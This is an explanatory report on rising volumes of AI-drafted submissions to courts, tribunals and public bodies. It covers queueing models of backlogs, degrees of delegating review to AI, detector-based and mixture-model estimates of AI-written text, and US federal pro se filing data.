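# Rising volumes of AI-written submissions and the use of AI to review them

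## The argument that cheap drafting forces reliance on AI review

A review body is an office that must consider what others submit to it and then decide or respond. In a court, a person files a claim, the other side answers, and a judge rules. A patent office examines applications for exclusive rights to an invention and compares each one with the prior art, meaning everything already public. Planning authorities take objections before they permit a building, and rulemaking agencies take comments before they issue a regulation. Anyone who sends a text to a review body, whether a company or a member of the public, is a submitter. The office usually has a duty to consider the submission, meaning a legal obligation to take it into account and, in some procedures, to answer it.

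Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made submissions easy to write, and some review bodies now use AI to get through them. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, describe the result as an arms race in courts, legislatures, academic journals and hiring. Some institutions stopped accepting new submissions, while others responded by using AI themselves. A stronger claim than theirs is that review bodies have no real alternative to using AI, and that their use of it will bring in still more AI-written submissions, until machines do both the writing and the reviewing.

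### Effort as an unplanned limit

Many of these procedures never set a firm limit on how much one person may send, and for a long time a limit was hardly necessary because submissions were hard to write. Shah and Levy (2026) explain in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that a civil complaint in a US federal court must state the correct basis for the court's jurisdiction and include enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, and that preparing one requires knowing procedural rules that vary with the type of case. These requirements put suing pro se (the US term for without a lawyer) out of reach for most people.

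*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the effort of making a submission an implicit filter, which kept participation within what human staff could read. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) similarly argues that the services hit hardest by AI-assisted requests, such as civil claims and objections to tax valuations, owed their resilience to "friction rather than design". Friction here means anything that makes submitting harder, including the work of learning the rules, the paperwork and the strain of dealing with officials repeatedly. A chatbot reduces all three to some degree, since it can explain a regulation in plain language, write the legal text and draft the follow-up letter after a refusal.

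Nobody had to decide that offices should process everything promptly. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that the habit could persist because the labour of drafting kept the number of submissions down. The habit did occasionally fail, even without advanced tools. After the 2020 US election, coordinated activists flooded local election offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to retrieving documents. That took organisation, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that one person can now do something similar at almost no cost per letter.

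### More submissions, and longer ones

Volume here means the total reading load, which is the number of submissions multiplied by the work each one takes. Either factor can grow without the other. Naito compares two patent applications. One has three claims (the numbered statements that define what the patent would cover) and a ten-page description. The other has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Each counts as one application, but checking every claim in the larger one against every reference would take an examiner 4,000 comparisons.

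Schmitz and colleagues distinguish growth in the number of requests from growth in their length or complexity. Of the 84 affected government services in their dataset, they coded 60% as receiving more requests and 90% as receiving longer or more complex ones, with half in both groups. In the German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. A chatbot may also add work by citing an irrelevant or invented source, which somebody then has to look for. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, a November 2026 report on complaints to UK public bodies, describes growth in both the number and length of complaints, with no extra budget for the staff who deal with them.

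Very long submissions and large numbers of short ones need different remedies, because a cap on submissions per person does not shorten the 4,000-page letter and a page limit does not reduce the number of short letters when ten thousand arrive.

### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose a tribunal can finish 100 cases a week on average, and cases arrive at random. The simplest model in queueing theory, known as M/M/1, treats the tribunal as a single desk with random arrivals and randomly varying handling times. As long as arrivals stay below capacity, the average time a case spends in the system, from filing to decision, is:

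average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Both rates are in cases per week, so the answer is in weeks. Multiplying it by weekly arrivals gives the average number of open cases.

| Arrivals per week | Average time to a decision | Open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 weeks | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 110 | no stable average | 10 more every week |

With capacity for 100 cases a week, a 10% rise in weekly arrivals, from 90 to 99, makes the average case take ten times as long. At 110 arrivals a week, the backlog keeps growing. After a year it reaches about 520 cases, which would take more than five weeks to clear even if nothing new came in.

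Longer submissions also cause delays, even if the number of submissions stays the same. If each case takes 10% more work, the same staff finish about 91 a week, and with 90 arrivals a week the average time from arrival to completion rises from 0.1 weeks to 1.1. With 20% more work, capacity drops to about 83 a week and the backlog grows by nearly seven cases a week.

Real offices have many desks and take urgent cases first, and the formula describes long-run averages, so a brief surge does less harm than it suggests. Staff under pressure also speed up, which keeps the backlog down, but they read less carefully, and review eventually becomes nominal, meaning that the person who approves had no real chance to notice or correct an error. The curve keeps its shape despite these complications, so an office close to capacity still has almost no room for a small increase. Schmitz and colleagues note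 that tight budgets keep many public services close to capacity.

British employment tribunals, which hear workplace disputes, seem to be receiving more claims than they can handle. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the backlog of individual claims rose 55% in the year to March, to 64,000. That implies roughly 23,000 more open claims than a year earlier, so about 440 more claims arrived each week than the tribunals resolved. Tribunal judges warn that AI is adding to the volume and complexity of submissions, but the backlog figures don't show how much of the rise, if any, is due to AI.

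Capacity can grow too. Naito's model lets volume grow by a constant percentage each year while hiring adds a constant amount of capacity. Under those assumptions, volume always overtakes capacity eventually, at the time *t* that solves (1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*(1 + *at*), where *g* is the yearly growth of volume, *s* is starting capacity divided by starting volume, and *a* is the yearly addition to capacity as a share of its starting level. If volume grows by 10% a year and new staff add five cases a week each year, the tribunal with 90 arrivals and room for 100 reaches this point after about 2.2 years. At 30% growth with no later hiring, doubling the staff at the outset delays it by only 2.6 years. Capacity can keep up indefinitely only if its percentage growth is at least as fast as that of volume. Naito says that the growth rates are assumptions, and the result depends on them entirely.

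### Five degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting an AI system do a step that a person used to do. "AI review" can refer to any of five such steps, and they differ a good deal in what they leave to people:

- Search. A patent examiner has an AI tool look for earlier documents that resemble the claimed invention, then reads them.
- Sort. An ombudsman, an office that investigates complaints against public bodies, lets software rank new complaints by urgency. This is triage: ordering submissions by urgency, type or apparent merit before anyone examines them fully. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* lists better triage and more technology among the ways UK ombudsman schemes are coping with demand, though not every triage system uses AI.
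- Summarise. A planning authority runs thousands of comments on a local plan through a tool that reports how many favour it and why.
- Draft. A benefits office has AI write its standard letters, and an official checks and signs them.
- Decide. An agency lets the system settle routine cases alone.

Schmitz and colleagues found that governments were already doing most of this in one place or another. But when an office had adopted AI because of a surge in submissions, the tool nearly always handled only one step.

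The first two steps, search and sorting, save less reading than one might expect. A search tool helps examiners find documents faster, but they still have to read the submission itself. Sorting changes who waits, and it reduces the work only if the lowest-ranked cases then get a shorter reading or none, in which case the ranking has partly decided them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make a related point when they call any triage system a high-stakes filter whose errors shape who gets heard. Summaries make large savings possible because officials can stop reading the original altogether, but it then becomes hard to say that a person has considered the submission.

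### The argument in six premises

The section on "congested bureaucracy" in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues states nearly all of the argument, though its conclusion is as much about restrictive gates as about AI. The argument needs six premises.

1. *Cheap drafting raises volume.* People submit when the benefit they expect exceeds the cost, so a fall in cost brings in new submissions even if nobody's chance of winning improves. Something like this happened before chatbots: when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite.

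2. *The look of a text no longer shows which submissions deserve attention.* A coherent, well-argued letter used to be a costly signal, an action that shows something about the sender because it would not be worth its cost to senders of another kind. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a public consultation that checks every identity, so that no comment is fake. If everyone has a chatbot as ghostwriter, polish still stops tracking how much a person knows or cares.

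3. *The body must consider them all.* The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, with five times its usual submissions in early 2023, simply stopped accepting stories for a while. Courts do not have that option. US federal courts cannot refuse cases wholesale, as Shah and Levy observe, and UK public bodies, in Local Government Lawyer's account of AI-written complaints and requests, have legal duties to consider, verify and meaningfully respond to what they receive.

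4. *Human reading capacity cannot grow to match.* A magazine can hire editors. Only an act of Congress can add life-tenured federal judges in the United States, and their number has grown modestly for decades. Elsewhere the obstacle is more often money or the years it takes to train an examiner.

5. *Inflow cannot acceptably be limited.* Fees, caps and identity checks all reduce the number of submissions, but they may also keep out people with good claims and little money. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of self-represented plaintiffs in US federal courts, concludes that the courts should adapt rather than restrict litigants. The word "acceptably" carries most of the weight here, and not everyone grants it. Naito separates a right to submit from a right to immediate processing. In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned litigants that courts "cannot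 provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings, as Mach reported in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (2026).

6. *AI review then draws in more AI submissions.* If AI shortens the queue, filing becomes more attractive. If software does the first reading, submitters have a reason to let software write for it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the situation to a congestion game, in which each person gains by sending more to be noticed and everybody ends up with a slower channel. A witness from a UK complaints body described both pressures to a UK Parliament committee: the body was aiming for a 10% gain in efficiency from digital tools while AI was also driving up demand.

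Premises 1, 3 and 4 produce the overload. Premises 2 and 5 rule out two ways for a body to cope with it, skimming for the submissions that look serious or letting fewer in, which leaves delegating review to AI. Without premise 6, the process could end after one round of new software and a shorter queue. Premise 6 makes it a self-reinforcing cycle and extends the conclusion to submitters, because a person who writes every letter unaided now competes with people who do not.

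The list rests on the unstated assumption that AI can do the reading tolerably well. It also leaves out that a body could change what it asks for, say by replacing the free-text letter with a short structured form. Schmitz and colleagues count such redesign among the main options, but say it is slow and often needs new legislation.

### Three senses of "forced"

People who argue about whether all this forces reliance on AI review often mean different things by "force," and the answer depends on which meaning they use.

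Delegating review to AI would be physically unavoidable if there were more text than any workforce the body could assemble could read, however much money it had. The queue arithmetic alone does not establish this, since a tribunal that receives 110 submissions and has room for 100 needs 10% more staff. If growth continued for long enough, the volume might reach that point.

Reliance on AI review could be legally unavoidable. The law may require a body to consider every submission by a deadline and forbid it to charge a fee or turn anyone away, while the legislature funds too few people to do the work. The body then has no lawful alternative to using AI, even though no rule explicitly requires it. A legislature could remove this compulsion by changing the duty, the deadline or the budget. The law can also discourage AI review, since many legal systems restrict automated decisions by government.

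AI review may instead be just the easiest option. More staff, a fee or a redesigned form would all work, but the body picks AI because it takes less money or time, or causes less political trouble. Whether AI is the easiest option depends on local circumstances and can change from year to year. It may not be. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments facing a surge to turn first to fees and other friction, because these are the quickest to put in place.

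One sense can also apply to a single office when another does not. For example, a court may find AI the cheapest way to sort its filings while the law still requires a judge to make every decision.

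## Estimating how many submissions are written with AI

Few submitters say whether a chatbot helped them, so researchers and review bodies have to estimate how many submissions are AI-written. They can run a detector on a random sample, compare writing style with texts from before ChatGPT, fit a statistical model to a whole collection, or rely on what officials notice as they read. For complaints and court filings, estimates range from about a tenth to nearly a half, partly because the methods measure different things.

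### A detector and a random sample

An AI detector is a program trained on many human-written and AI-written texts. It scores a new text by how closely the wording resembles each kind. Shah and Levy used Pangram, a commercial detector, on complaints from US federal civil courts. For each year from 2019 to 2026, they picked a random day, then a random case filed that day, and repeated this until they had 200 complaints. They removed the header that the courts' computer system adds and sent the rest to Pangram. They counted a complaint as AI-generated if Pangram gave a probability above zero that it was.

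The detector flagged one of the first 800 complaints, from 2019 to 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so that flag was almost certainly a mistake. That puts the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts wrongly marked as AI-written, at 1 in 800. The share of complaints flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and people who represent themselves (pro se litigants), but too few of the latter. It comes from a public archive that collects court documents when users of a browser extension open them, and those users are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers. If pro se litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the figure for all complaints is higher than 18%.

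### From the flagged share to the true share

The flagged share differs from the true share because detectors make two kinds of error. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 complaints are AI-written. A detector that catches 90% of AI text flags 180 of them, and at one false positive in 800 it also flags one of the 800 human-written complaints. The flagged share is then 18.1%, although the true share is 20%. To work backwards from what the detector flags:

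true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches. Shah and Levy did not measure it on complaints. They cite a benchmark on other kinds of text in which Pangram missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI-written texts. If that held for complaints, the true share of AI-written complaints would be barely above 18%. If the detection rate were 60%, the true share would be about 30%.

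The 18% figure is also uncertain because it rests on only 36 of 200 complaints. A different random sample of 200 could easily have given a few more or fewer, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 13% to 23%. The table shows the correction applied across that interval.

| Detection rate | True share if 13% flagged | If 18% flagged | If 23% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 20% | 25% |
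| 80% | 16% | 22% | 29% |
| 60% | 22% | 30% | 38% |

The false positive rate is uncertain too, since one error in 800 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.7%. This hardly affects the 2026 estimate, but it matters a lot for 2023, because the 1% flagged that year amounts to two complaints, both of which could be mistakes.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, made the same kind of correction for 5.1 million web pages. They estimated false positive rates from pages collected before 2022 and detection rates from collections of labelled AI text, allowed both rates to vary by type of page, and included the uncertainty in their final estimate. For one of their two detectors, the detection rate on English text ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the collection. A detection rate of 60% to 90% for court complaints therefore seems about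 right, if slightly pessimistic, though none of these studies tested it directly.

### The dispute over detectors

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to any use of detectors. It says that Shah and Levy's benchmark contained no legal text, and that detectors disproportionately flag non-native English writers, miss paraphrased text, and do worse on mixtures of human and AI writing. The objections vary in strength, and some, such as the missed paraphrased text, would push the estimate up. The response also wrongly describes all 1,600 filings as self-represented.

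The point about legal text holds for missed AI writing but not for false positives. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran Pangram 4.1 on 24 public datasets and found that it caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. One of the co-authors works for Pangram. The datasets included essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, but no court filings. For false positives, Shah and Levy had better evidence than a benchmark because they had 800 real complaints from before ChatGPT. They didn't test how many AI-written complaints the detector catches, which would require having several chatbots draft complaints from realistic facts.

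Georgetown has better reason to distrust benchmark error rates in general. Visokay and colleagues set an openly available version of Pangram's detector to a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text. It then flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 old pages. False positive rates therefore depend heavily on the detector, and the only safe way to learn a detector's rate is to run it on older texts of the same kind as those being checked. Even this test assumes that people still write as they did in 2021, but some may have picked up phrases from chatbots.

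The evidence is worse for non-native writers, though none of it concerns Pangram. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to an English editing service. On texts from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. After light editing by a native speaker, the share of texts flagged fell by 9 percentage points for one detector and rose by 7 for another. Shah and Levy's old complaints presumably include some by non-native writers, but there may be few because pro se litigants are under-represented. One false positive in 800 for the whole sample doesn't rule out a much higher rate in a small group.

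Paraphrasing makes it much harder to catch an individual who has used AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors on 642 published abstracts that an AI model had rewritten to different degrees. One detector, Pangram, missed under 3% of the abstracts that the model had written from scratch, but between 20% and 36% of those that the model had only polished. After a "humanizer", a tool sold for disguising AI text, had reworked the AI versions, both detectors missed about 96% or more of them.

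But detectors miss some AI text, which makes the flagged share too low. If a third of the people who draft complaints with AI also ran them through a humanizer, the detection rate would drop to about 66%, and a flagged share of 18% would mean a true share of about 27%. Georgetown's concern that detectors miss paraphrased text is therefore a reason to think that AI drafting is more common than Shah and Levy report. Litigants probably use humanizers less than students do, because courts rarely punish people just for drafting with AI.

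Mixed texts are harder to dismiss, because a complaint usually combines the plaintiff's facts and grievance with a chatbot's sentences. Desai and colleagues tested this combination separately by asking general-purpose models to judge who wrote the prose. The strongest models recognised AI prose built on human ideas only 77% to 81% of the time. The researchers did not score Pangram on these texts, because its makers count a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. There may be no single correct figure for the share of complaints that are "AI-written", because it depends on whether the definition includes cases such as a litigant who writes three pages and asks a chatbot to tidy the grammar.

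### A style score calibrated on older complaints

Or Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, avoided commercial detectors and built a simpler measure that anyone can inspect. He collected 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, filed between the 2018 and 2025 fiscal years in civil rights cases and a category called "other statutory", and measured three features of each:

- how much sentence length varies (AI prose tends to be more even);
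- how often words appear that chatbots overuse;
- how varied the vocabulary is within a short moving window of text (AI prose tends to be more varied).

Each complaint gets a rank from 0 to 1 on each of three features, with 1 the most AI-like. A complaint is flagged if its ranks add up to more than 2.25, an average above the 75th percentile.

Some people have always written this way, so some complaints from before ChatGPT also cross the threshold. Cohen-Sasson subtracts the pre-ChatGPT share from the later one. The net increase is 13.9 percentage points among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely, 4.3 points among those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose, and 9.8 points overall.

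The score passed four checks. In one, the flagged share rose almost in step with the number of ChatGPT users and with Google searches for "AI", though this is weak evidence because the share would correlate with nearly anything else that grew steadily after 2022. In another, all three features had moved in the expected direction. In a third, the increase stayed between 10.3 and 15.4 points under stricter and looser thresholds.

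The most convincing check was whether the three features appear in the same complaints. Before ChatGPT, 2.1% of freely written complaints were in the AI-like range on all three, about 1.3 times the share expected if the features were unrelated. Afterwards, 8.3% were, or 2.6 times the share expected. A gradual change in how people write could shift each feature separately, but it would not so obviously make them occur together more often.

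None of the checks used complaints known to be written by a chatbot, so the score's detection rate is unknown. The 13.9 points are only the numerator of the correction formula, which still has to be divided by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. If the score caught half of AI-drafted complaints and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, for example, the true share would be about 31%. Subtracting the older share also attributes every change in style to AI. If the people who sue without a lawyer today differ from those of 2019, some of the increase is unrelated to chatbots.

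### Estimating a share without judging single texts

One way to estimate how many submissions are written with AI is to run a detector on each text and count those it flags. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the proportion for a whole collection, without classifying individual texts. It uses a mixture model, which treats the collection as a blend of human and AI writing and finds the proportions that best explain the words in it.

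A single word can illustrate the method. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human-written sentences and 35 of every 1,000 AI-written ones. If it appears in 4.4 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, the estimated AI share is (4.4 − 1) / (35 − 1), or 10%. This is the earlier correction formula, with a word in place of a detector. The method doesn't require classifying individual sentences, and people who like the word don't distort the estimate because the human rate already includes them.

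The real method uses all the common adjectives at once:

1. Collect texts from before ChatGPT, then have a language model write new ones from the same instructions.
2. For each adjective, count the share of sentences that contain it in the human texts and in the AI texts.
3. Use these shares to calculate, for every sentence *x* in the new collection, how probable its adjectives would be if a human had written it, *P*(*x*), and if an AI had, *Q*(*x*).
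4. Find the AI share *α* that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising the sum of log[(1 − *α*)*P*(*x*) + *αQ*(*x*)] over all sentences.
5. Test the method on blends with a known AI share.

Liang and colleagues first applied their method to peer reviews for AI conferences, where the word "meticulous" had become about 35 times as common. They estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in those reviews, and found no such change in reviews for the *Nature* journals.

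Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied the method to public writing, including 687,241 complaints about banks and other financial firms to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The estimated share of AI-assisted text in the complaints was 1.5% before ChatGPT, which was all error, and rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. It reached roughly 24% on one press-release service and 14% for United Nations press releases. They also tried patent applications, but these stay unpublished for 18 months, so there were too few recent ones to say much.

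In tests on blended complaints, the method estimated 17.1% when the true figure was 15%. Correcting for this error would put the final estimate for complaints between 15% and 16%. But Liang, Zhang and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because the model classifies chatbot text as human-written if a person has heavily edited it. They can't tell whether growth slowed after mid-2023 because most willing users had already started or because newer chatbots were harder to detect. The method depends on a list of words that chatbots use unusually often, which differ between chatbots.

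The 17.7% is not directly comparable with Shah and Levy's 18%, because the mixture model estimates a share of sentences, while the detector test gives a share of complaints. If 17.7% of sentences are AI-written, about one complainant in six may have let a chatbot write everything, or every complainant may have used one for a paragraph. These situations are very different for the work of a review body.

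A mixture model is well suited to comparing groups. The AI share was 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere, and slightly higher in places where fewer people have a degree. These estimates don't require accusing anyone of using AI, but officials can't use them to identify which letters a chatbot wrote.

### What officials notice

Most review bodies have no detector results and rely on what their staff notice. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints information for agencies* (2026) lists signs of an AI-written complaint, including very formal or legal language, a rigid structure, repeated phrases, laws that don't clearly apply, and a placeholder the user forgot to fill in. The placeholder is good evidence of AI use, but most of the other signs would also fit a complaint that someone copied from an online template without using AI.

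Officials learn about AI use mainly when it goes wrong. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, with the number growing from year to year. These filings reveal careless use, but they can't be used to estimate the share of all filings written with AI, because litigants who check the chatbot's sources don't leave this kind of evidence. Officials' general impressions are unreliable for the same reason. An official who spots ten AI-written letters a week doesn't find out how many others they mistook for human writing.

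The Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes between consumers and financial firms, estimated from an early, small sample that AI had contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. Regulation Tomorrow reported the estimate, which the service gave in its response to a UK review of AI in finance. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* gives a similar figure, up to a third, for recent complaints. People who respond to an initial assessment are already well into a dispute, so they may not be typical of all complainants.

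Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, has asked applicants whether they use AI. Its president said that AI-generated language is "pretty easy to spot" once one knows it, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. The Commission then ordered outside research. Shannon and Rothfield (2026), in *Drowning in dismissal claims*, report its preliminary finding that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal and related cases use AI to prepare and lodge their claims. In a survey, 40% of applicants said they had done so.

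This is more than twice the share that Pangram flagged in US courts, but both figures could be right. The countries and the kinds of case differ, and a survey also counts people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the claim themselves. It also misses some users who won't admit to using AI. Clayton Utz's *Mopping up AI Slop* explains that the Commission has required disclosure of AI use since 20 October 2026. That should give the Commission a running count, though it will leave out anyone who doesn't disclose.

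### Cause, merit and authenticity

Finding AI-written text in court filings does not show that AI brought the cases there. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes this objection to Shah and Levy's work in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, arguing that everyone uses AI to write everything. For example, suppose two tribunals each receive 1,000 claims, 200 of them AI-written, and those 200 claimants would all have given up without a chatbot in one tribunal but would all have claimed anyway in the other. A perfect detector would report 20% for both, so evidence that AI led to more claims has to come from filing counts.

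Detectors analyze a submission's wording, so their results don't show whether it has merit. A worker whose employer withheld wages has the same claim whether she or a chatbot wrote the letter. Desai and colleagues found that the best models can often identify who supplied a text's ideas as well as its prose, but even if a chatbot supplied a legal argument, a judge still has to decide whether the argument is correct.

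Drafting a submission with AI doesn't make it fake. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager who speaks English as a second language, told Law360 that he and his son used AI to draft their complaints against several universities after they could not find a lawyer willing to take the cases among some 80 lawyers and legal organisations. A detector would be right to flag those complaints as AI-written, but real people are behind them. Somebody could also write a fake comment by hand and sign it with a stolen name.

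### Why a flag is a poor reason to reject a submission

False positives that barely change an estimate of the AI share can still deny people a hearing. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 submissions, 2,000 of them AI-written, and rejects everything that Pangram flags. At one false positive per 800 human-written submissions, it wrongly turns away 10 people. If the real rate is 0.7%, which Shah and Levy's data don't rule out, it turns away 56. The estimated AI share would then be off by only about half a percentage point. A statistician could correct that later, but the correction wouldn't give the 56 people a hearing. If the errors fall mostly on second-language writers, that won't be visible in the overall rate.

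Karr and colleagues' results suggest that such a policy would also punish the wrong users. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts that an AI had only polished, but under 4% of AI versions run through a humanizer. Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector score should not be sufficient evidence of misconduct. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026), which used Pangram to track AI writing in government documents, likewise recommends reporting trends across many documents over making confident claims about single ones.

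For most purposes, a review body doesn't much need to know who wrote a particular letter. Ombudsman Western Australia tells agencies that AI use doesn't matter if they can understand the problem, and that if they can't, they should ask the person to explain it in their own words. Rejecting flagged submissions would also make estimates of AI use less reliable. Detectors can estimate how common AI text is partly because litigants now have little reason to disguise it. If a flag could lose them their case, many would start using humanizers, and the detection rate would fall by an amount nobody could measure.

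## Whether AI drafting has increased filings

Testing the first premise, that easier drafting raises volume, requires filing counts, because complaints containing AI-written text might have been filed without AI. The best counts come from US federal courts, which have long recorded whether each party had a lawyer.

### Twenty years of federal filings

Shah and Levy combined the courts' yearly tables with a database of individual cases, more than 4.5 million in all. They left out suits by prisoners, who file under different rules, and organised mass litigation, which in 2020 brought 196,000 pro se filings to one Florida district. For 18 years, about 11% of the remaining cases involved someone without a lawyer. Then the share rose:

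| Fiscal year | Pro se cases | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2023 began two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share is higher throughout in the case database, at 14.1% in 2022 and 19.9% in 2025, but it rises by about the same amount.

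Nearly all the growth came from unrepresented plaintiffs. Cases with only the plaintiff unrepresented rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with only the defendant unrepresented fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Easier drafting would produce this pattern, because plaintiffs, unlike defendants, choose whether to start a case.

The growth was also nationwide, with all but six states having more pro se cases in fiscal 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. Vermont was the most extreme case, going from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs there wanted the court to order the immigration service to decide a delayed application. Applicants were sharing instructions online, and one Reddit guide described having Microsoft Copilot write the petition and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Vermont has little effect on the national figures (without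 it, the 2024 share would be half a percentage point lower), but it is the clearest example of AI helping people to file.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson tested whether the national change was a sudden jump or a gradual acceleration. He used an interrupted time series, which fits separate trends to the quarters before and after a date and checks whether the level or slope changed. The share of cases by pro se plaintiffs grew by 0.08 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by 3 points a year after it, with no statistically significant jump at the release itself. By late 2025, the share was about eight points above the old trend, and adjusting for the pandemic made almost no difference.

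A gradual acceleration fits a technology that people take up over several years, but it also fits anything else that grew steadily after 2022. Everyone in the country got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and neither paper claims to have shown cause and effect.

### Who files when drafting gets cheaper

In Shah and Levy's model, a person with a possible claim can do nothing, hire a lawyer, or sue without one. Doing nothing is worth zero. Hiring a lawyer is worth the expected payoff minus the lawyer's fee. Suing alone usually has a smaller expected payoff, and the person's own effort is subtracted from it. The person sues if either way of suing is worth at least zero, and picks the better one. AI reduces the effort of suing alone and may also improve the result.

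Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000, and AI cuts the cost of doing the work oneself from $2,000 to $800. Two people might then face these choices:

| | With a lawyer | Alone, without AI | Alone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $4,000 − $5,000 = −$1,000 | $1,500 − $2,000 = −$500 | $1,500 − $800 = $700 |
| Ben | $9,000 − $5,000 = $4,000 | $5,000 − $2,000 = $3,000 | $5,000 − $800 = $4,200 |

A person who uses AI to sue without a lawyer adds to the number of pro se cases, but adds to the total number of cases only if they would not otherwise have sued. If they would have hired a lawyer instead, the total is unchanged.

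In the model, a lawyer's value to a client, *V*, is the improvement in the expected payoff plus the effort saved. People hire a lawyer when *V* is at least the price, *p*. If AI lowers *V* by an amount *a*, the pro se share rises by roughly *a* × *f*(*p*), where *f*(*p*) measures how many people had a *V* close to *p*. The formula assumes a fixed pool of people who sue, so strictly it describes only people like Ben.

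The counts suggest that many of the new pro se plaintiffs would not otherwise have filed. By Cohen-Sasson's figures, pro se plaintiffs filed about 2,270 more cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, while represented filings fell by about 1,020. Even if that entire fall came from people who filed pro se instead of hiring a lawyer, more than half of the pro se increase would still be new cases. The number who switched may be higher than 1,020 a quarter if represented filings would otherwise have grown.

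The model also predicts more growth in the kinds of cases that people were already willing to bring without a lawyer. Shah and Levy ranked 86 case types by their pro se share before AI and split them into a "simple" group, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and a "complex" group, such as patents and product liability. After 2022, the pro se share rose sharply in the simple group but barely changed in the complex one.

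This contrast is weaker evidence of uneven growth than it appears. If pro se filings doubled everywhere and other filings stayed the same, a pro se share of 20% would rise to 33%, but a share of 4% would rise only to 8%. Shah and Levy's court-activity figures imply that the number of pro se cases per court grew by about 88% in the simple group and 80% in the complex one, although Vermont's immigration cases, which count as complex, may explain some of the 80%. Cohen-Sasson's breakdown by subject is better evidence that growth was uneven. The pro se share rose by more than seven percentage points in civil rights cases, hardly changed in intellectual property cases and fell in Social Security cases.

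### What happened to the additional cases

Recent cases are hard to compare with older ones because many haven't finished. If half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen, the only finished cases from last spring are the short ones, so the courts seem to have sped up. Shah and Levy therefore looked at the first 180 days of each case and left out cases that were not yet 180 days old.

By this measure, pro se cases take about as long as they did in 2015–2019. A court close to capacity should have slowed down, so federal courts either had spare capacity or now spend less time on each case.

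Both the number of pro se cases and the work in each one seem to have grown. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. A docket entry is a line in the official record for a motion, a response, an order or a hearing. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases rose by about 87%. Cases in which both sides had lawyers also generated 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

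Outcomes changed little among pro se cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed 63% of them, up from 60%, while settlements rose from 20% to 23% and losses fell from 19% to 13%. Pro se parties clearly won fewer than 1% of these cases both before and after.

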